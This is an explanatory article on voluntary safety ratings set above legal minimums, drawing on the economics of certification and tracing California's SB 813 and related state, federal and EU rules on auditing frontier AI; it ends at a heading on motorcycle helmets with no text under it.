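# Voluntary safety ratings above a minimal legal standard for AI

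## How a voluntary tier sits on a legal minimum

A voluntary safety rating is a mark or score that a product can earn by meeting a stricter standard than the law requires. Motorcycle helmets, cars, food, buildings and household devices have such ratings or labels, and US officials have considered them for artificial intelligence.

A shop may sell two motorcycle helmets that are both legal, only one of which carries the sticker of a private laboratory that tests to a harder standard. That helmet costs more to produce because the maker used better materials and paid for the test. The rider usually covers the difference through a higher price. An employer or a public body may cover it by buying only helmets with the sticker, or the maker may accept a smaller profit. If nobody covers the cost, the better helmet will stop being sold, however well it protects.

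The legal minimum, or floor, is the standard that every product must meet before it goes on sale. A voluntary tier is a stricter standard that a maker may choose to meet and advertise. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* describes the same division in the professions, where a professional cannot practise without a licence but can practise without a certificate.

### The parts of a scheme

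Any scheme needs someone to write the standard, someone to test products against it, someone to pay the tester and someone to act on the result. One organisation can do several of these jobs. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces an early American case to 1894, when a board of fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories. The bureau charged a fee to test electrical fittings and devices and report on their safety, which let makers of good equipment distinguish it from inferior products.

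Testing can be more or less strict. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and nobody outside tests it before sale. Under third-party certification, an outside body, the certifier, tests or audits the product before it may carry the mark. Accreditation is a higher authority's approval of the certifier itself. American smog inspections illustrate why certifiers need some such check. An inspector known for easy passes can attract more business, so many motor vehicle departments test the inspectors anonymously, as Dranove and Jin report. The certifier's counterpart in AI policy is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a state designates to assess AI systems at the request of their makers or users.

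Whether the seller or the buyer pays the tester affects what buyers learn. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares the two arrangements in a market with one buyer, one seller who alone knows whether the good is of high or low quality, and a certifier that always reports honestly. When the seller pays, only a seller with a high-quality good buys the test, so the buyer can infer the quality from whether the good has a certificate. When the buyer pays, the absence of a test reveals nothing about quality. Buyers also want tests most when they are most unsure, so a profit-seeking certifier sets a price that keeps them unsure. These results depend on the certifier's honesty, and the model leaves out manipulation, though the paper mentions a case of it. Stiftung Warentest, a German testing body with a state subsidy, used to order its test products from the producers,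 noticed that producers were manipulating them, and now buys them off the shelf.

A rating scheme may give a pass/fail mark or a graded rating, such as a score or number of stars, that ranks products against each other. In the United States, large appliances must carry the EnergyGuide label, which gives exact figures for energy use, while the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a threshold. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) adds that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep the exact test results confidential. Makers have reason to like this, since one with a middling product may stay out of a scheme that publishes scores but join one that publishes only a pass.

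Graded ratings can become less useful through bunching at the top, when most products have the best grade and the rating no longer separates them. In data from eBay's British marketplace, Elfenbein found that a "top rated seller" badge helped sellers more in categories where few others had one.

A safety mark has commercial value only if someone acts on it. Individual shoppers may, but a stronger incentive is a purchasing requirement, a buyer's rule to purchase only products with a given certificate or grade. Many American health insurers have long applied a similar rule, refusing to reimburse treatment at hospitals that the industry's own commission has not accredited.

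### Four ways a legal minimum can be weak

A legal minimum can be weak in four different ways, and a voluntary tier has to address each one differently.

- A low bar. The test is sound and products really do pass it, but passing does not protect people very well. A stricter standard is the natural remedy.
- Self-certification. The written standard may be perfectly adequate, and the trouble is that some products on sale do not meet it. Here a mark can be worth having at the same level of safety as the law, provided that an outside body tests before sale.
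- Narrow scope. The law covers some products or hazards and leaves out others. A statute on AI might apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and leave out everything else. A tier can test what the law omits.
- Slow revision. A demanding standard becomes an easy one as products and hazards change. A private body can often rewrite its test sooner than a legislature can amend a statute.

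A voluntary tier achieves little if it addresses the wrong weakness in the legal minimum. If makers falsely declare that they comply, a stricter standard that still relies on their own declarations will not solve the problem. AI may need more than one of these remedies at once, since its legal minimum is still limited.

### Why a good product needs a mark

Where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, good ones may not sell at all. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed this with used cars whose quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a possible buyer values it at one and a half times x, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owner knows x. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at three-quarters of p, which is less than the price, and because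 the average is worth less to them than the price at any price, nobody trades.

A legal minimum can restore trade in this market. Suppose the law bans every car of quality below 1. At a price of 2, all remaining owners will sell. The average quality is then 1.5, and buyers value the average car at 2.25, which is more than the price. But the minimum cannot reward anyone for building a better car, because the owner of the best car still gets the same price as the owner of the worst legal one. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, and said that school diplomas and degrees certify people in the same way.

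If proof of quality costs nothing, sellers should come forward without any compulsion. The best seller discloses first, to escape being taken for average. The second best is now the best of those who stay silent and has the same reason to speak, and so on down until only the worst is left. Economists call this unraveling. Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind it:

- quality has a single, well-defined dimension;
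- sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers do not;
- disclosure is free;
- competing sellers do not react strategically to each other;
- buyers will pay something for any improvement;
- buyers are alike;
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence;
- everyone knows the spread of quality on the market.

Each of these can fail. When disclosure costs money, only sellers above some threshold disclose. Two competitors may both keep quiet because a clear comparison would start a price war. Buyers may not notice silence, or may read nothing into it, and restaurants have usually not shown their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Even cigarette makers with less harmful brands have had a further reason to keep quiet, because buyers would have learned from an honest comparison how harmful all cigarettes are. A safety mark can have the same problem if it draws attention to a danger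 that buyers had not considered.

Creane, Jeitschko and Sim also find that certification can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse, resulting in low welfare. Once the best products are certified, the average quality of the rest falls. A legal minimum limits how far it can fall, which is a reason to maintain the minimum even where a voluntary tier above it is successful.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

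So far the certifier has reported what it found. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asked what a certifier with no rivals would choose to reveal. In the class of markets he studied, it does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains. For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect to get. If the certifier passes everything above 0, buyers will pay 50 for a certified product and nothing for an uncertified one. Every maker will then pay up to 50 for the certificate, even though buyers can't use it to tell which products are better. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

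The result depends a good deal on how the certifier charges. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can publish exact grades and earn the same profit as it would by blurring them, if its fee may vary with the grade. In the example it would charge nearly 80 for a grade of 80 and 20 for a grade of 20, or 50 on average. With a flat fee of 50, the maker of a product graded 20 would not pay for an exact grade, so the certifier has to blur the grades to keep that customer. Flat fees therefore have a drawback for regulators, who favoured them for credit-rating agencies after the financial crisis of 2007–09 because fees that rise with the grade invite inflated grades.

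In Pollrich and Strausz's model, the blurring harms nobody because quality is fixed in advance and every product sells anyway. But makers choose how safe their products are. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets producers choose quality and also finds that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals of it. Producers then invest less in quality than they would if information were complete and free.

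Other models qualify or strengthen this account. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, finds that a monopoly certifier can have reason to reveal more, in ranked levels, when buyers already have a rough idea of quality. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. Certifiers may not be driven by profit, however. Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, point out that environmental label certifiers are often non-profit organisations close to bankruptcy rather than monopolists capturing an industry's gains.

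### Raising the floor or adding a tier

A government that wants a safer product could raise the legal minimum instead of backing a voluntary mark. *Certification and Minimum Quality Standards when Some Consumers are Uninformed* (Buehler and Schuett, 2012) compares the two in an industry with two firms, where better quality raises a firm's fixed costs and only some buyers can observe quality. A stricter minimum brings the two products closer together in quality, which intensifies price competition and may deter a firm from entering. Certification restricts nobody's choice and can leave the products further apart, with higher profits. When few buyers are informed, firms are willing to meet an ambitious certification standard, and certification then increases welfare more than the minimum does because it deters entry less.

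This finding covers only two firms and their customers, and its comparison of certificates with laws depends on market entry, so it does not show that certificates are better in general. For a product that also endangers bystanders, a government would have to include their losses in the comparison. Concern about entry also arises in AI policy. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US agency NTIA considered compulsory certification before release, which amounts to licensing. It judged this impractical for all AI systems and recorded the worry that licensing would favour established companies. It thought a voluntary regime could promote competition around trustworthy AI if it was rigorous and independent enough.

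### Labels with several tiers

A sponsor can also offer a label with several levels, such as silver and gold. Fischer and Lyon ask when it should. In their model, buyers all prefer greener products but differ in how much they will pay for them, and they cannot tell how green a product is even after using it. Many small firms each make one unit. Some can improve cheaply and others cannot, but for both the cost rises with the square of the standard. An environmental group sets standards to maximize total improvement, while a trade association sets them to maximize total profit.

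A basic tier gives low-cost firms an easier standard to fall back to. To keep them in the top tier, the group has to lower the top standard by exactly as much as it raises the basic one. Suppose the model has 100 buyers, 20 low-cost firms, and 30 high-cost firms with twice the costs. The low-cost firms alone could bear a standard of 0.8, for a total improvement of 16. If the group adds a basic tier at 0.25, the most the high-cost firms can bear, the top standard drops to 0.55, but the total improvement rises to 18.5 (11 from the top tier and 7.5 from the basic one). With 30 low-cost firms and 20 high-cost ones, a single ambitious label at 0.7 achieves 21, while two tiers again achieve only 18.5. The group therefore adds a basic tier when most firms have high costs and the gap in costs is large. When the gap is small and the certified market is not too big, it may prefer one basic label that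 every firm can meet.

The trade association never wants all firms on one standard. When it offers a basic tier, it sets that tier's standard low to protect the prices that top-tier firms can charge. If the association and the environmental group compete and each can offer several tiers, the environmental outcome is worse than if the group alone issued labels. Competition may help when each label has a single tier, though *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014), an earlier model by the same economists, shows that a second label can reduce the environmental benefit even when both labels are always accurate.

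A legal minimum is like a basic tier that every firm must accept. Firms can fall back to it as they would to a basic tier, and a higher minimum leaves them less to gain by exceeding it.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry sells 1 million units of a product a year. Reaching the higher tier costs the maker 10 more per unit, plus a fixed 1 million for design and testing. A fifth of the units go to buyers who will pay 15 more for the mark, and the rest go to buyers who will pay nothing extra. The maker earns 5 on each of 200,000 units, or 1 million, which just covers the fixed cost.

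Now a large organisation adopts a purchasing requirement that brings another 100,000 units into the tier at the same price. The total margin comes to 1.5 million and the profit to 500,000. The extra buyer is valuable because the first 200,000 units already cover the fixed cost, so the whole margin on each further unit is profit.

Trust matters even more than volume. If buyers come to think that only 60% of marks are true, a mark is worth 9 to them (60% of 15), which is less than the 10 it costs to earn one honestly. An honest maker then loses money on every unit, however many it sells, and the tier collapses. A much smaller loss of trust can also make the mark unprofitable, since even a maker selling 300,000 units needs buyers to believe that about 89% of marks are true to cover its fixed cost. Shapiro and Vu (2025) model error-prone certification in a market with two sellers and find that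 one effect of the errors is to make buyers' beliefs about the sellers more alike, which is what an honest maker pays to avoid.

Now suppose the law requires half the improvement in every unit. The voluntary tier gave a fifth of the units the full improvement, an average of 20% of it per unit. The law raises that average to at least 50%, which is plainly better. The tier can now sell only the other half. If costs and benefits halve, that half costs 5 per unit and sells for 7.50. On 200,000 units the margin is 500,000, which does not cover the fixed cost of 1 million.

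| Case | Units in the tier | Extra price | Extra cost per unit | Result after the fixed cost of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing buyers only | 200,000 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Purchasing requirement added | 300,000 | 15 | 10 | profit of 500,000 |
| Buyers believe 60% of marks | 200,000 | 9 | 10 | loss of 1.2 million |
| Law compels half the step | 200,000 | 7.50 | 5 | loss of 500,000 |

Under such a law, the maker would have to sell 400,000 units in the tier to break even. That figure assumes that the fixed cost stays the same and that both halves of the improvement cost the same per unit. If the fixed cost also halved, the maker would break even at the same volume as before. But the first half of an improvement is often cheaper than the second. Under the rising costs that Fischer and Lyon assume, the first half would cost 2.50 per unit and the second 7.50. Buyers will pay only 7.50 for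 the second half, so the maker could not recover its fixed cost at any volume of sales.

The worst case is a weak law that requires only a tenth of the step. The tier then earns 4.50 on each of 200,000 units, or 900,000, which is too little to keep it open, and average safety falls from 0.2 to 0.1. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* reaches a similar conclusion in a model of two competing firms, where the better firm responds to a legal minimum by lowering its own quality, and average quality may fall. A stronger law can still be worthwhile, since requiring half a step from everyone produced much higher average safety than the tier did. But that law costs 5 on each of a million units, and four-fifths of the buyers had shown no wish to pay for the added safety.

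### Delaying law or preparing it

The example takes the law as given, but in practice a voluntary scheme may affect whether a law is passed at all. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a technical director in the home appliance industry who said the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

Their model has three stages. Identical firms first commit to a level of voluntary pollution cuts. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter rule, which the firms lobby against. Finally, the firms produce. Firms can prevent the law only when the cost of organising lies in a middle range. If it is very high, consumers pose no threat, so firms need not do anything. If it is very low, firms would have to cut so much to stop consumers from organising that they do better to wait for the law.

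When firms prevent a law by acting voluntarily, consumers can be better off than if they had lobbied for the law, because they save the cost of lobbying and would probably have won a law that fell short of the ideal. Maxwell and his co-authors prove this under particular assumptions about how lobbying works, and they acknowledge that the voluntary cuts may be even further from the social optimum than the law would have been.

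Maxwell and colleagues studied seventeen toxic chemicals, unregulated at the time, whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with proportionally more members of conservation groups had lower releases, which fits the idea that firms respond to the threat of regulation. But federal law also began to require public disclosure of toxic releases in 1987. Maxwell and colleagues read this as a further increase in that threat, though embarrassment could also explain some of the fall.

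*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. This suggests that a tier reached by only a fifth of the market would do little to hold off a law, and that an easy pledge signed by the whole industry would be more effective.

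The opposing argument is that a voluntary scheme makes a later law easier to pass. It produces a working test and products that pass it, so opponents can no longer tell legislators that the standard is impossible to meet. Car rollovers offer a partial precedent. Congress required disclosure of rollover risk in 2000, and Dranove and Jin credit that disclosure with fostering the minimum performance standards set up in 2005. Because the disclosure was compulsory, the case shows that published ratings can lead to a legal minimum, but not whether voluntary ratings do so as readily. Makers already in the tier may not push for a law at their level. It would burden their rivals, but it would also end the premium they charge for meeting a higher standard.

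## California's two-tier plan for AI and what became law

In June 2026 a California bill, SB 813, proposed two published standards for AI. The lower one would have tracked state law, and the upper one, an "advanced safety standard", would have recognised systems that went well beyond it. The legislature removed both before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The law sets up a way to approve certifiers but includes no higher standard for them to apply.

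### The legal minimum in December 2026

The American legal minimum for AI consists mostly of duties to publish and report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, set the pattern. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect whistleblowers, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must disclose more, as Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025) explains. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they handle catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

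The act goes a little further than disclosure, because a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. But the developer writes the framework, and the act does not set how safe a model has to be. One draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocol. The final act does not include that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

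New York came closer than California to setting a level of safety. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped the prohibition and made the act similar to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as versions of one template.

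Illinois added a requirement for yearly audits by an independent third party. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the act the first American law to require such audits of large frontier developers. These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) notes.

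The Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. The audit does not certify that a model is safe, and a developer that fully follows an undemanding framework could receive a clean report.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, providers must also test the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duty to mitigate risks concerns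 safety itself, but the act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The United States has no general federal AI statute. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks and submit to audits by federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

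The American minimum is therefore narrow, and outside Illinois it relies largely on what developers declare about themselves. It also makes a higher tier hard to define, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a developer has exceeded a duty to publish a framework. By contrast, a helmet can beat a legal limit on impact force by a measurable amount.

### Protection from lawsuits as the reward

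SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March 2025, a plan for certifying AI replaced that text. The redlines in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much the plan changed afterwards.

| Version | Who chooses the certifiers | Standard for the product | What certification or an audit brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | The certifier's own | A defence to most injury claims |
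| May 2025 | Attorney General | The certifier's own, under state regulations | A presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | The certifier's own | A certificate |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | The commission's advanced safety standard | Evidence of exceeding the minimum |
| September 2026 (law) | Government Operations Agency | None set by the state | An audit that a court may weigh |

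In the March 2025 version of the bill, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could have rejected a plan but not modified it. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the standards as voluntary, with legal protections available to developers who met them. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have been protected from liability, even for carelessness, unless it had committed intentional misconduct.

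The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as near-total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The analysis also warned that certifiers could lower their standards to compete for clients, and noted that the bill's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. It suggested that the trust of consumers, businesses and government purchasing officers could arguably be enough of a reward for certification.

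The committee approved the bill 10–0 after McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the weaker version as a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. An injured person could overcome it with contrary evidence. By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs, and they would certify models that met their own requirements.

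Each change preserved more of injured people's rights but gave developers less reason to pay for a certificate. By January 2026, TechNet, a technology industry association that opposed the bill throughout, was complaining that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The complaint had merit, because the new version removed immunity without replacing it. Immunity would have offset the cost of the higher tier for developers, at the expense of people injured by AI.

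### The two standards of June 2026

The version of 16 June 2026 moved the job of writing standards from the certifiers to a seven-member commission drawn from business, academia, civil society and labour. The commission would publish two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would set out how to judge whether an AI system met the requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would identify systems that substantially exceeded those requirements, incorporated emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable outcomes for safety, efficacy, reliability and security.

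The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs as "effectively super-auditors", with the expertise to apply the advanced standards. The commission would label each standard with its tier and the type or use of AI it covered, so a medical chatbot and a hiring tool could have had different ones. Outside experts could propose advanced standards of their own. Each had to include criteria for assessing:

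- the system's safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness;
- the reasonably foreseeable risks of developing, using or misusing it;
- the adequacy of measures to prevent, reduce and respond to those risks;
- whether the remaining risk was appropriate to the system's purpose, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm;
- whether the system needed monitoring or reassessment after release;
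- whether the responsible company had adopted internal safety standards and kept to them.

The fourth criterion would have been the hardest to apply because it required a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. American law on frontier models had avoided that judgement, and the word "appropriate" left it to the commission. The phrase "substantially exceeds" also left much to the commission, which would have had to invent most of the higher tier instead of raising an existing threshold, because the legal requirements were largely procedural.

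The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advisory or work as regulations that had bypassed the usual rule-making procedure. The committee suggested more staff, or working groups that would draft individual standards for the commission. TechNet objected that a Californian definition of exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules. This would burden developers who sell nationally, although a voluntary standard can't block a sale the way conflicting laws can.

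### What the August amendments removed

On 24 August 2026 legislators removed the commission and both standards from the bill. The new text required an IVO to have expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so, whereas the earlier text had defined an IVO by its ability to judge whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, took over designating IVOs.

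The last round of amendments changed the bill's definition of an audit. In the 24 August version, a "covered AI audit" assessed whether a system or model met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. In the final text, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply, though IVOs may still test models. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* had called for IVOs to provide "an independent crash-test of the product", not an audit of paperwork.

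The same round dropped a ban on any financial dependence on the company being assessed. An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from that company, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This removes an obvious reason to pass a bad product, but it also rules out fees that rise with the grade. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, such fees let a certifier publish exact grades without losing profit. Without them, a profit-seeking IVO may prefer to issue a simple pass.

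### The law as signed

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing them. The statute sets no deadline for the first designation. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and the agency must consider the applicant's expertise and independence. Once designated, an IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding and governance.

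SB 813 does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to "new audit requirements". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system, which limits what a developer can claim in its advertising.

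SB 813 could still lead to higher standards. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They could identify a demanding standard that a private body has already written. But SB 813 does not require them to find one above the legal minimum, nor does it specify who formally decides that a standard counts as identified.

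If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit as evidence of care, but the injured person could still show carelessness. An audit that found problems might help the injured person, which could deter some developers from commissioning one. Developers probably gain little in practice, since courts could already consider whether a company had complied with industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California observed in 2025 when arguing against the immunity.

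A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Its final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. They must describe their procedures, report the limits of each audit and keep their records for ten years. They may not audit their own work, and for 12 months they may not assign a former employee of the audited company to audit matters that person was responsible for there. Licensed accountants can satisfy several of these requirements by following their profession's own rules.

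The registry covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it does not cover a purely private higher tier. A laboratory that scored models on its own stricter test, without reference to state law, would apparently not have to register. California will therefore supervise auditors of legal compliance more closely than those who vouch for higher standards.

### The case for private verification

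The idea behind SB 813 appeared earlier in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not make companies answerable to the public.

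Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who opt in. Certification would protect these developers from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injury or damage, when customers misused their models. SB 813 as signed neither requires companies to buy oversight, as Hadfield and Clark's plan would, nor gives them a strong reason to want it, as Ball's would.

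Supporters also made arguments that do not depend on a liability shield. Fathom contended that independent bodies could adjust their tests as the technology changed, and pointed to private standards in financial reporting and green building. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. It also praised the June version for giving developers who exceeded the minimum "a credible way to show it". Such a signal would have addressed Akerlof's problem of buyers who cannot tell good products from bad, but the August amendments removed it. The argument about keeping up with the technology still applies to the final law, since the agency can revise its criteria without new legislation.

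### Untested methods and voluntary audits that become expected

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 even after the amendments of 24 August (BSA, 2026). It argued that methods of auditing AI differ with the system, the risk and the purpose, and that the state might give official weight to particular benchmarks before anyone knew which ones worked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) takes a more favourable position but also warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

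This is a strong reason not to certify models as safe on today's tests, but a weaker reason to delay setting standards for auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups had opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing lacked professional standards and ways to discipline auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to independent oversight. Auditors are unlikely to develop reliable methods without doing audits, so waiting for the field to mature could take a long time.

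BSA prefers international standards, and impact assessments and risk management programmes that companies run themselves. SB 813 partly accommodates the preference for international standards by directing the agency to align with existing standards where practicable. The company-run assessments and programmes amount to self-certification, though they may still improve a company's decisions.

BSA also complained that an applicant could become an IVO without minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of its methods. In partial response, the last amendments required applicants to document their competence and made the criteria for independence more specific, but the statute still requires none of the three. If the agency does not add them, the designation could make a weak auditor look better than it is. Buyers would then have reason to discount the work of every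 IVO, including careful ones.

The objection about voluntariness came from BSA, which predicted that companies would commission audits defensively once a statute treated them as relevant evidence. It asked for a clause to prevent anyone from using the lack of an audit on its own to prove negligence. The final law provides only that it does not create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard. Companies will therefore probably face some pressure to commission audits, though perhaps not much more than ordinary negligence law would create once audits became common. A supporter of higher tiers might welcome this pressure, since a developer who needs a good audit for its legal defence has a reason to pay for one even if customers don't ask. However, the developer might buy the easiest audit that would impress a court.

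### Pilots, studies and plans that become compulsory

SB 813 grew out of a wider campaign. Fathom was looking for lawmakers in more states to introduce the model by late 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). TechNet's letter against the June version mentioned a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio. A pilot suits a field with untested methods because a state can learn what an assessment costs and reveals before creating a permanent designation. An earlier version of SB 813 also allowed voluntary pilots, but legislators removed that provision along with the commission.

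Virginia chose to study the matter first. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a law for licensing IVOs, which legislators could consider in early 2027. This addresses BSA's complaint about haste, but it delays both the evidence a pilot would provide and any benefit to buyers.

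The federal discussion draft goes further than any of these. It would require a large frontier developer to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Illinois requires auditors to assess only whether the developer followed its framework. If Congress passed such a law, much of what an advanced tier might certify would become part of the legal minimum.

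Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body whose scheme would begin as voluntary and later become compulsory. Companies that expect the requirement would have a reason to prepare for it even if no customer will pay extra, which is an advantage over a permanently voluntary tier. Early participants would also supply evidence about which tests work. But they might press for tests they could already pass, since they would be helping to write their own future obligations.

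Anthropic's public position has changed in a similar way. In 2024 the company expected the law to eventually require some kind of third-party testing, but wanted to try prototypes first because the right standards were not yet obvious. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests of the most powerful models and for government power to block or reverse their release. He compared AI with aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. A voluntary period can prepare for such a system but doesn't guarantee that it will follow.

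### Higher tiers as levels of assurance

None of these laws specifies what a more demanding audit would involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer's claims and therefore how confident an outsider can be in the conclusions.

The lowest level resembles the outside testing that leading developers already arrange, in which an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and with limited access. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. At the fourth level, verification is continuous and designed to withstand deliberate deception by the developer. This level of assurance could support an international treaty, whose parties would have good reason to doubt each other's statements.

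Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with biological weapons. Each higher level of audit would give a buyer better grounds for believing that claim. An auditor at the lowest level might send the model dangerous requests for two weeks and report how often it complied. A more thorough audit could examine internal test results, interview staff and check that customers get the version the auditor tested. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need evidence that the developer had not hidden a less restricted model or altered its records.

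This would solve part of the problem with "substantially exceeds". A state could require the lowest level from everyone, and developers could advertise that they had passed a higher one. The difference would be fairly easy to describe even where the law sets no limit on risk. But a thorough audit can confirm that a model is dangerous, and a safer model may have had only a brief audit. Buyers would need to see the auditor's findings alongside the level, or they might assume that a thoroughly audited model is safe.

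Higher levels also cost more and expose more of a developer's secrets. An auditor who can see unreleased models and security arrangements becomes a target for spies and thieves, so the auditor's own security would have to improve as its access grows. SB 813 addresses this in a small way by listing cybersecurity lapses among the grounds the agency must consider for suspending or removing an IVO.

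## Helmets: the DOT minimum, the Snell mark and the Virginia Tech ratings

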